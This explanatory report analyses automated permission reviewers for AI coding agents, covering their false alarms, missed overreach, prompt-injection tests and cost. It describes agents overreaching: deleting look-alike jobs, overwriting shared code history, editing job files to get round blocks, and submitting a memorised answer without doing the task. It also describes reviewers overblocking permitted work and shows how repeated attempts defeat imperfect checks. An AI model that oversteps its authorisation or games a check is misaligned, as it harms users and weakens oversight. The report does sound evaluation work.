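Anthropic argues that many users would be safer with an automated reviewer than with prompts they barely read. To support this, it compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live business database would score 7 for severity.

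Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The rates differed at every severity level. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so differences in flagging could produce the gap. For example, the two modes might have equal numbers of sessions, with 63 in each causing serious unrequested harm. If the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 with automated review, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if sessions with automated review run longer and contain more harmless actions that the software flags.

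Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from automated review to checking each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work in which an agent could damage a live database, and the reported advantage of automated review could be too large. It could instead be too small if careful developers prefer manual approval in general.

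Allow rules may explain some of the gap. Automated review ignores the broadest ones and checks the commands they would have allowed, so some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may have come from actions that a rule allowed and the user never saw. That would still favour automated review over manual mode as people actually use it, but it would not show that the automated reviewer judges better than someone who reads the prompt.

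Anthropic could learn more by studying its own change of default. On 14 August 2026, automated review became the default for new sessions on several plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. Comparing all sessions from just before and just after that date, whatever mode they used, would remove much of the bias that comes from users choosing their own mode.

The evidence on productivity has similar problems. Anthropic says that at business customers that adopted automated review, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). If the prompts caused the whole difference, developers who kept them would be losing a fifth of their possible output. But early adopters may already produce more or have tasks that suit agents better, and Anthropic does not explain how it made the comparison.

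Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of finished work, because an agent that runs for longer can produce more of them but a lower proportion of useful ones. In Cursor's data for June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Developers accepted 67% of the pull requests from the one-turn conversations into the shared code, but only 59% of those from the longer ones.

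Gusto's analysis found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a denial. Vorwerck cites this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't measure whether the denials were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions if the reviewer checked 26 harmless actions in each.

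### A second queue for the security team

Agents can also set off alerts that someone other than the user has to deal with. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, examined about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells software for sorting alerts. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. Coding agents open shells, read stored passwords and download software, all of which can look like a break-in.

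The monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026, to nearly eight times its starting level. Elsewhere the post gives an 18-fold rise over six months and does not explain the difference. Either increase could reflect more people using agents and new customers joining Intezer, so it does not show that each agent became noisier.

Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. The confirmed attacks were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, and none came from a company's own agent. About one alert in 5,000 was correct as a warning of an attack, or about one in 17 if risky practices are also counted.

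Bypass mode accounts for much of the difference between these two measures. The main risk Fishbein found was agents running without permission prompts, and the commands that started these agents were also the largest source of false positives. Flagging such a command as an intrusion is a false alarm, but the security team may still want to know that an employee has turned off the prompts.

Intezer's software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and sent 5.4%, or about 3,900, to a person. Intezer classified the alerts itself and has a commercial interest in showing that most are noise that software can handle. The false alarms were concentrated, with one detection rule at one customer producing 55% of all the alerts rated "critical". Fishbein identified the cause as a coding agent setting up its working environment.

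A coding agent acts through the user's account, so the alert names a person who may know nothing about the action. Before agents, activity that an employee did not recognise was a strong sign that an attacker had taken over the computer. Now analysts must first check whether an agent was responsible. Fishbein recommends running agents in an isolated environment, partly because this makes their activity easier to tell apart from the user's.

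Most of these alerts came from rules for detecting intruders. Employees who paste documents into a chatbot or connect an AI application to a company account rarely trigger those rules, though one customer had a sizeable group of data-protection alerts about uploads to AI tools. The 94.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a DLP alert about an agent would be false.

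## Classifier tests: the false alarms and misses of automated reviewers

The 0.4% false-positive rate used in the calculations above comes from Anthropic's own test of Claude Code's automated reviewer in March 2026. In November, outside researchers found that a later version wrongly blocked 37% of the permitted actions in one set of tasks and 12% in another. Both results can be right because the tests covered different work. Anthropic sampled its employees' everyday actions, while the researchers used deliberately vague requests, along with simulated payments and messages.

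### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Anthropic sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. In the first, Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that match the user's narrower allow rules. In the second, it allows edits to files inside the project folder, because a developer can usually inspect and undo them. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

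The reviewer works in two stages. First, a language model is told to err towards blocking and gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model is told to reread the same material and reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the longer second one.

The reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes the tool output because it could contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed more overreach when both were added back. A version that received only the tool calls missed the least, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

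This design limits what the reviewer can do about data loss. Suppose the wholesaler's agent queries the order database, saves the result and uploads the file. The reviewer receives the query and the upload command, but not the 400 rows in the file. It therefore can't mistake order numbers for card numbers, but it can't notice real card numbers in a sheet the employee believes contains only orders either. A DLP rule that scans the file could catch that leak. The reviewer could catch a confidential design that matches no DLP pattern, if the command showed it being sent to a strange address.

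More than twenty rules define what to block, and further instructions explain how to infer the user's consent. An action is not authorised just because it would help with the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an order. In one of Anthropic's examples, taken from an internal incident, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

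The reviewer also relies on a list of the organisation's trusted destinations. Anthropic tells administrators that any destination not on the list is a potential route for a leak, so the reviewer may block the wholesaler's daily upload until the administrator adds the haulier's website. Anthropic does not describe how its own staff had configured this list when it measured the 0.4%, so a company that keeps the default settings could have more false alarms.

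### What the second stage gains and loses

For the March test, Anthropic used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic leaks. The leaks included posting sensitive data to outside sites, sending code to untrusted repositories and hiding passwords in web addresses.

| | False positives on real traffic | Misses on real overreach | Misses on synthetic leaks |
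|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but can add misses. Assuming all 10,000 employee actions were harmless, the first stage raised 850 false alarms and the second released 810 of them (95%). The second stage also released about 39 of the 982 leaks that the first had flagged (4%) and five or six of about 49 cases of overreach (11%). Overreach seems harder than leaks to distinguish from ordinary work.

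The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate on cases like these runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 220 cases.

The interval doesn't account for uncertainty from how the cases were chosen. Employees had refused these actions at the time or someone had flagged them later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage and compared designs on the same set, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new cases. The interval for the synthetic leaks is narrower, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but real leaks may be easier or harder to recognise.

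The 0.4% is also uncertain because Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 calls included file reads and project edits, which never reach the reviewer. If half the calls were of these types, the false-positive rate among reviewed actions would be 0.8%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but accepted something that only resembled consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Similarly, if an employee told an agent to send the haulier "whatever it needs", the reviewer would have to determine whether that covers customers' phone numbers.

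### Absolute denials and destination checks

By August, Anthropic had stopped relying on consent for the most serious leaks. It put sending code or secrets to an outside destination among the actions that the reviewer should never approve, even when the user asks. Users who still want to take such an action must run it themselves or leave automated review. Organisations can add their own absolute denials.

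This change addresses the most common cause of misses, because a reviewer that ignores consent can't misread it. But the change also makes false alarms harder to resolve, much as DLP false alarms are harder to resolve when the sender can't override a block. An employee who can't explain the upload to the reviewer may switch to bypass mode and leave it on for the rest of the session.

Anthropic warns administrators that an exception added by a developer can override one of the organisation's softer rules. For actions that must never run, it recommends fixed rules that block a command before the reviewer considers it.

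Anthropic also changed the reviewer so that it now checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. The same command can be routine for one repository and a leak for another, and its wording may not show which. Unlike a stricter threshold, this information could reduce both false alarms and misses.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested some of these changes in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one caught.

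Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, the reviewer went from missing 12 in 100 of those attacks to missing about eight, including six it had missed before and two it had previously caught. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic cautions that Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

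Anthropic's August article gives no false-positive rate for the strengthened reviewer, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more. The November test is the closest substitute, but it covers a later version of the reviewer and doesn't cover everyday work.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

AmPermBench is a set of 128 computer-administration requests that are often vague about what an AI agent may act on. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test Claude Code. The agent had to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or old branches of code. Each permitted target resembled others that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with a similar name. A language model compared the agent's actions with an answer key, and a person who rechecked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

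| | Overreach blocked | Overreach allowed | Permitted action blocked | Permitted action allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the reviewer checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Among the actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the overreach and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions. It blocked both kinds at about the same rate, so a block gave the user no evidence that the agent had gone too far. On Anthropic's leak test, a block raised the odds that an action was a leak by a factor of about 236. Here the corresponding factor for overreach was slightly below one.

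When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited the project's own list of jobs or files instead, which had the same effect in the test environment. Counting these edits raises the miss rate to 81.0%. Missing these edits probably matters less for leaks, since editing a local file doesn't send it anywhere unless another program publishes the folder.

The reviewer blocked more actions, both permitted and forbidden, when the stakes were high. In environments marked as shared or live, its misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false positives rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Some of those false positives were repeats, because the agent resubmitted blocked commands one target at a time. Ji and colleagues stress that their results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tests deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic acknowledged at launch, in *Auto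 mode for Claude Code*, that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with newer versions of three coding agents, including Alibaba's Qwen Code. They added simulated banking and workplace-chat tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. The agents never proposed an action that overreached in those tasks, so the researchers could measure only false-positive rates there.

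| Reviewer | Overreach missed | Permitted administration actions blocked | Permitted banking and chat actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 0.7% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 13% |

Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so the table is not a fair ranking of the reviewers. The counts are also small and vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 cases of overreach to Claude Code's reviewer, it missed 10 one time and 16 another.

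The 12% may be more relevant to DLP than the 37%, because paying someone or sending a message is closer to sharing data than restarting a server is. If errors at that rate were independent, an agent that sent ten harmless messages would have a 72% chance of at least one false block. But the tasks were simulated and had attacks planted in them, so the rate for a company's routine messages could be far lower.

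### Why stating the limits reduced both errors

Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of each request's limits. But Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 cases of overreach in their own runs broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but did not say that it could delete only the user's own files.

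They then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Misses before | Misses after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The extra sentence also helped the agents. When they repeated the tasks with it, none attempted any overreach, so the reviewers had none to catch.

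The requests alone are not to blame for the earlier errors. Anthropic's stated policy treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, so the reviewer should have stopped the agent from guessing at targets, whether it guessed right or wrong. The reviewer blocked 37% of permitted actions, and many of those blocks may therefore have followed the policy as written. But the policy failed in the 54% of overreach that the reviewer missed.

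Yang and colleagues wrote the extra sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. An employee in a hurry would leave things out. The wholesaler could instead put a standing limit in the agent's settings, though someone would still have to keep it up to date. For example, the limit could allow order sheets to go to the haulier and stop customer records from leaving the company.

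Using a more capable model did not remove the need for clear limits. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the model in Claude Code's reviewer, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one because the new model refused to answer any request at the second stage, and the software treats a missing answer as a block. False positives on 224 permitted banking and chat actions rose from 23 to 134.

Letting the reviewer read tool output helped only when the request had clear limits. When several models took the same test, misses on vague requests were 58% without tool output and 62% with it. On requests with clear limits, tool output reduced misses from 9% to 2%. A command to cancel job 4812, for example, doesn't show who owns the job, but tool output can. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't read tool output, so it gives up this benefit to protect against planted instructions. The study can't show whether that tradeoff is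 worthwhile, because no attacker planted text in the reviewers' input.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found a similar effect from the wording of the rules themselves. Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product checks agents' actions against such rules. The study tested fast models that return a probability for each rule without writing any text. The test cases were invented tool calls, written and labelled by language models. In one version, each rule was a single sentence, such as a definition of permanently deleting data. Another version added examples of what each rule did and did not cover.

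With the added examples, detection improved for all 23 models compared. For one model, Jev 1.14, detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. On 16 new scenarios, the share interrupted fell from 25% to 6.7%.

Jev's interruptions also show how errors add up when each action is checked against many rules. With the one-sentence definitions, its false-positive rate averaged only 2.49% per rule, but each action faced 23 rules, and a false positive on any of them could interrupt the work. If these errors were independent, 44% of harmless actions (1 − 0.9751^23) would trigger at least one false positive. The observed rate was lower, at 30.6%, partly because errors clustered on the same actions. An administrator who keeps adding rules can therefore end up with an intolerable number of interruptions, even if each rule looks accurate.

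When Beno cut large actions to their first 16 kilobytes, detection rates fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models. Only 20 actions were large enough for this test, but the result suggests that models may miss more in big spreadsheets if they see only the beginning.

### Harmless uses of sensitive tools

StepGuard is a small open model that judges an agent's tool call before it runs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, went through all 575 of its errors on five test sets by hand and gave each a main cause. Of the 307 false positives:

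- 134 (43.6%) were harmless uses of sensitive tools.
- 79 (25.7%) involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely, such as a planted instruction it ignored.
- 64 (20.8%) were clumsy work, such as poor planning, that the model took for danger.
- 30 had other causes, including ten outside actions that the user had authorised.

A model that flags every use of a payment tool makes much the same mistake as a card detector that flags every sixteen-digit number. Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent this by including ordinary uses of the same tools in the training data. That helped on one test set, but harmless uses of sensitive tools were nonetheless the largest category of false positives.

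The 43.6% is a share of the errors, not the rate at which StepGuard blocks harmless uses of sensitive tools. If most harmless examples in the test sets involved sensitive tools, this category would be the largest even if the model treated all tools alike. Measuring the effect of a tool's sensitivity would require comparing false-positive rates for sensitive and ordinary tools.

The 268 misses were more varied. Missed malicious intent was the largest group, with 53, and 47 were violations of authorisation or privacy.

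StepGuard's training also shows why a balanced score can be a poor goal. After the first round, it classified 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. A second round gave more weight to whichever group had the higher error rate. Accuracy fell to 86.4% on unsafe cases and rose to 78.4% on safe ones, which still left a false-positive rate of 21.6%. Test cases are harder than everyday actions, but when leaks are rare, the threshold has to favour harmless actions far more strongly than an even balance does.

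### What OpenAI reports about Codex

Codex's reviewer handles only actions that would otherwise require a user's approval, mostly because they leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. It can also look things up but rarely does. It could therefore have more evidence about the wholesaler's order sheet than Claude Code's reviewer, but it is more exposed to text that an attacker has planted.

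Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on actions that OpenAI's staff had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% is a false-positive rate only if every staff approval was right. People approve almost everything, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The reviewer refused only 0.07% of all actions, including the many that stayed inside the sandbox. The two rates differ by a factor of 13, so it matters whether Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of staff-approved actions or of all actions.

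The Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of overreach on synthetic cases, compared with 7% in the test by Yang and colleagues. OpenAI's cases involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, where the action itself is a warning sign. In AmPermBench, a forbidden action can look exactly like a permitted one.

The reviewer's approval policy also contributed to its misses. OpenAI explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough authorisation from the user, so it doesn't always block an action that lacks permission. In one run where Yang and colleagues had stated the limits, the reviewer rated 76 of 84 cases of overreach as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the action small or reversible. This rule suits deleting a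 test file that has a backup, but it would be dangerous for uploads if the reviewer treated a short customer list as a small matter, because nobody can reverse a disclosure.

### Is an 11% miss rate good enough?

Anthropic reported in August that its reviewer had blocked 89% of dangerous commands. The software developer Willison (2026) objected that the other 11% would still have run. Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to approve every step, and worries more about prompt injection than about an agent's accidents.

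If a check sometimes fails, an attacker can exploit it by trying again. Claude Code's limit of three consecutive denials allows an attacker three attempts. If each had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the reviewer might reject every version of the same trick, or the attacker might practise on a private copy of Claude Code until one version works.

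Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a particular command before running the tests. The command looks routine, but it runs a second package that steals data. A reviewer that judges the command from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls might have no reason to block it.

Anthropic's evidence against this concern is a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 prompt-injection scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models under automated review. But with the reviewer off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly every attack on their own and left the reviewer almost nothing to stop. The Codex results better show how much a reviewer helps. With one of OpenAI's models, 19.03% of attacks succeeded under full access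 and 5.83% under automated review, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since changed its reviewer. Willison wants more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic has solved the problem.

The usual reply to the 11% is that it should be compared with what users would do otherwise. Paid testers let through 86% of the same commands, and bypass mode has no prompts. Anthropic conceded in March that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

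That comparison shows which approval mode to choose, but it doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable. Willison prefers to run agents in a sandbox, without access to data or tools that could do harm. The wholesaler could give its agent the order table but not the payment records, and let it reach only the haulier's website. The reviewer's misses could then expose little beyond the orders. Anthropic objects that a sandbox takes a lot of upkeep, since each new capability needs configuring.

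## Benchmarks: what blocked actions cost an agent in success, time and money

How much success, time and money an agent loses to a wrongly blocked action depends largely on what it does next. Suppose a check blocks the agent from uploading the wholesaler's order sheet. The agent can stop and report the problem, or ask the employee for permission. It can retry the same upload, which fails if the same rule applies again. It can look for a permitted alternative, such as typing the orders into a form on the haulier's website. It can also do the job badly, for example by sending a sheet without the order numbers and reporting the job as done, so that the depot can't tell which pallets to load.

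### Deny and continue

Anthropic calls its design for Claude Code "deny-and-continue". When the reviewer blocks an action, the software tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer path without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to the user. In March, Anthropic wrote that runs with no user to ask ended at that point, but such runs now continue.

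Ending every task at its first denial would take far more actions than letting the agent retry. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a job of 200 checked actions would take an average of (1/0.996^200 − 1)/0.004, or about 307 actions, if each false alarm forced the user to restart the job. It would take about 201 if each false alarm required only one retry. Restarting is even worse when false alarms cluster, because every new run would probably stop at the same order sheet. An agent that carries on can finish the rest of the job and leave only the sheet for the employee.

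At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false denials, so the session limit would rarely matter. At the 12% rate from the November test on banking and chat tasks, it would take only about 167. That rate would bring back the interruptions the design is meant to remove.

### Does a reason help the agent recover?

*LEANGUARD* (2026) gave agents either a bare denial or one with feedback about the missing requirement. Across five models, feedback cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, mainly because agents resubmitted hopeless calls less often. Agents met the requirement and got the call through for 9.1% of denied actions with feedback and 5.5% without it, though some of the denied actions should never have run. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

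Feedback works best on mistakes that the agent can correct. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested checks that return a specific correction, such as a missing customer number, and alert a person once the agent has used up its retries. The checks recovered 19.9% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. This kind of feedback wouldn't help when the haulier is missing from a list of approved destinations, because the agent can't add it.

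*APPA* (2026) describes a system that controls where data may flow and gives the agent a remedy plan after a block. Success on one benchmark fell to 35.0% without those plans, but was 56.5% when the researchers removed a different recovery feature instead. The system stopped every attack in both cases, so a security score alone would not have shown the difference.

Agents recover much more easily when the blocked action was never part of the job. In one set of 2,040 attacks in *APEX* (2026), the system blocked the attacker's planted call every time, and the agent returned to the user's task after a single replan in all but 11 cases. Those blocks were correct, but a false alarm may remove a step the job needs, so agents may not recover from false alarms at the same rate.

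An agent that needs approval for some actions completes fewer tasks when nobody is there to give it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applied a set of permission rules to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The success rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. The lack of an approver therefore accounted for 5.3 points, more than a third of the loss. A real person would also have taken time to reply.

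### Twelve agents under three policies

The most detailed evidence on cost comes from Boundary-Bench. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Each agent combined a model with the software that runs it, and tried every task three times under each of three policies:

- The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, a writable file system and unrestricted network access.
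- The non-root policy took away administrator rights.
- The strictest policy also made most of the file system read-only, allowed only a fixed list of 205 network entries and locked down privileges further.

The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. A blocked download produced an ordinary error with no explanation, so these agents got less help than Claude Code gives after a denial.

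Under the strictest policy, all 12 agents' success rates fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their running costs rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. The four agents below include those with the smallest and largest changes in each measure.

| Model | Success, open to strictest | Cost of 89 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% to 74.9% | $46.20 to $123.49 | $0.63 to $1.85 |
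| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% to 74.2% | $45.59 to $58.88 | $0.61 to $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% to 53.9% | $13.28 to $15.41 | $0.21 to $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% to 55.1% | $113.89 to $138.21 | $1.74 to $2.82 |

The last column combines the other two to show the change in cost per solved task. Luna's bill rose by only 16%, but each task it solved cost 55% more. Across the 12 agents, the cost per solved task rose by 38% to 193%. With three attempts per task, small differences between agents may be noise.

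Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required the agent to write to a protected folder, and one required data from a blocked website. The published totals imply that Grok 4.5 spent $1.28 on those seven tasks under the open policy and $47.85 under the strictest one. They accounted for 60% of its additional cost. The agent should have stopped early, and a limit on denials might have forced it to.

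The other 82 tasks still had a solution under the strictest policy. Agents rarely gave up on them:

| Outcome on 82 solvable tasks | Open | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. A user would often learn of the problem only when time ran out, or would receive a wrong result that looked finished.

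Some of the wrong solutions were nearly right. In one statistics task, agents succeeded in 88.9% of attempts under the open policy and in none under the strictest. They calculated correct answers in 34 of the 36 restricted attempts, but installed the software where other programs couldn't find it. For the wholesaler, this would be like saving a correct order sheet in a folder that the haulier can't open.

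A success score can also include attempts that gave the right answer without doing the task. One of the seven impossible tasks was to report the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) in a dataset on a blocked site. An agent that failed to download the dataset submitted the expected answer, 79,586, perhaps from memory. The benchmark checked only the number, and 13 attempts passed this way.

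### Workarounds and repeated attempts

To see where the extra money went, Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each under the open and strictest policies, using Luna. One task was to build CompCert, a C compiler, and the other was to train an image classifier with Caffe, an older program. The success rate stayed at about 84% on the compiler task but fell from 90% to 29% on the classifier task. Median cost roughly tripled on both (2.9 and 3.0 times).

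Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so a user could not have predicted from the bill which workarounds would succeed. The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed almost all of the increased cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. They gave a figure of 97% but did not specify whether it was a share of the added cost or of the runs.

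This rerouting stayed within the limits that the operating system enforced. For example, an agent that can't reach the usual package archive for the statistics language R can install the same packages from an approved archive. This harms nobody, and an administrator would probably be glad that the job got done.

An agent staying within enforced limits is less reassuring when the concern is a leak. The strictest policy restricted changing files but not reading them, and its approved destinations included Gist, GitHub's text-sharing service. So an agent could have posted a confidential file there without breaking a technical rule. Anthropic lists an attempt to share a script through Gist among the actions its reviewer should block.

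Of the 2,051 runs under the strictest policy with complete records, 675 hit at least one limit. Runs that hit a network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, and one run reached 171. An estimated 62% of network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same run. Package installers retry failed downloads automatically, so the model did not necessarily initiate these repeats. If every denied connection had raised an alert, 500 such runs would have sent the security team 5,250 alerts.

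The strictest policy lowered success and raised cost mainly on tasks where it blocked the benchmark's reference solution. On the 50 tasks where that solution still passed, the success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, and average cost was 1.14 times its open-policy level. On the other 32 solvable tasks, the researchers had to write a new reference solution. The success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and cost rose to 2.59 times its open-policy level.

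An administrator can therefore test a proposed policy before it restricts the organisation's agents, by running the usual procedure for each routine job under it. If the wholesaler's usual upload script fails, an agent given the same job will probably spend money looking for another way, so someone should approve a working route before the policy takes effect.

### What other designs add to the bill

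The operating system can refuse a connection at almost no expense. Other designs also pay for the checking itself, even when they block nothing.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In the checked versions, a model planned each step, proposed an action, and then acted as a verifier that could reject the proposal with a criticism. These versions used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent and 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. More than 95% of the rejection sequences contained a single rejection, so repeated rejections probably explain little of the increase.

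Tasks in which the verifier rejected something but no technical error occurred succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for tasks with neither. The paper describes recovery after a rejection as poor, but the two models were small and failed most tasks even without a rejection or error. Success dropped to 7.7% when both occurred in the same task, which is a stronger sign that interruptions can compound.

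Most of the successes also broke a rule. At most 5.3% of tasks in any setting reached the goal without breaking one. In one case, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so an unchecked agent looked up "John Doe" with an invented postcode, and the simulated shop accepted it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no independent replication of the verifier tax and rated the finding's certainty as very low.

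In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any outside data, and software controls how data moves through that program. Text planted on a web page therefore can't add new steps. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on AgentDojo, the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an undefended agent.

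The overhead depends on the kind of work. On 17 tasks that involved operating a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports 1.6 times as many input tokens and about 35 times as many output tokens with the defence, although the defended runs allowed five attempts per task. CaMeL also requires preparation. Its program is written before any tool output is available, so in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) the researchers had to add a description of every output format to get reasonable success. They regard this as modest work that an organisation does once.

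A fixed plan fails when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 such tasks for *AgentDyn*. The agent must respond to genuine instructions along the way, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning. Several defences that had done well on AgentDojo showed severe "over-defence", the paper's term for protection that stops legitimate work. The figures below are for GPT-4o.

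| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
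| CaMeL | Fixes the program at the start | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Suppose the haulier's site displays a notice that uploads have moved to a new page. An agent with a fixed plan would ignore the notice whether the haulier or an attacker had written it. This stops an attacker from diverting the orders, but if the notice is genuine, the haulier doesn't receive them.

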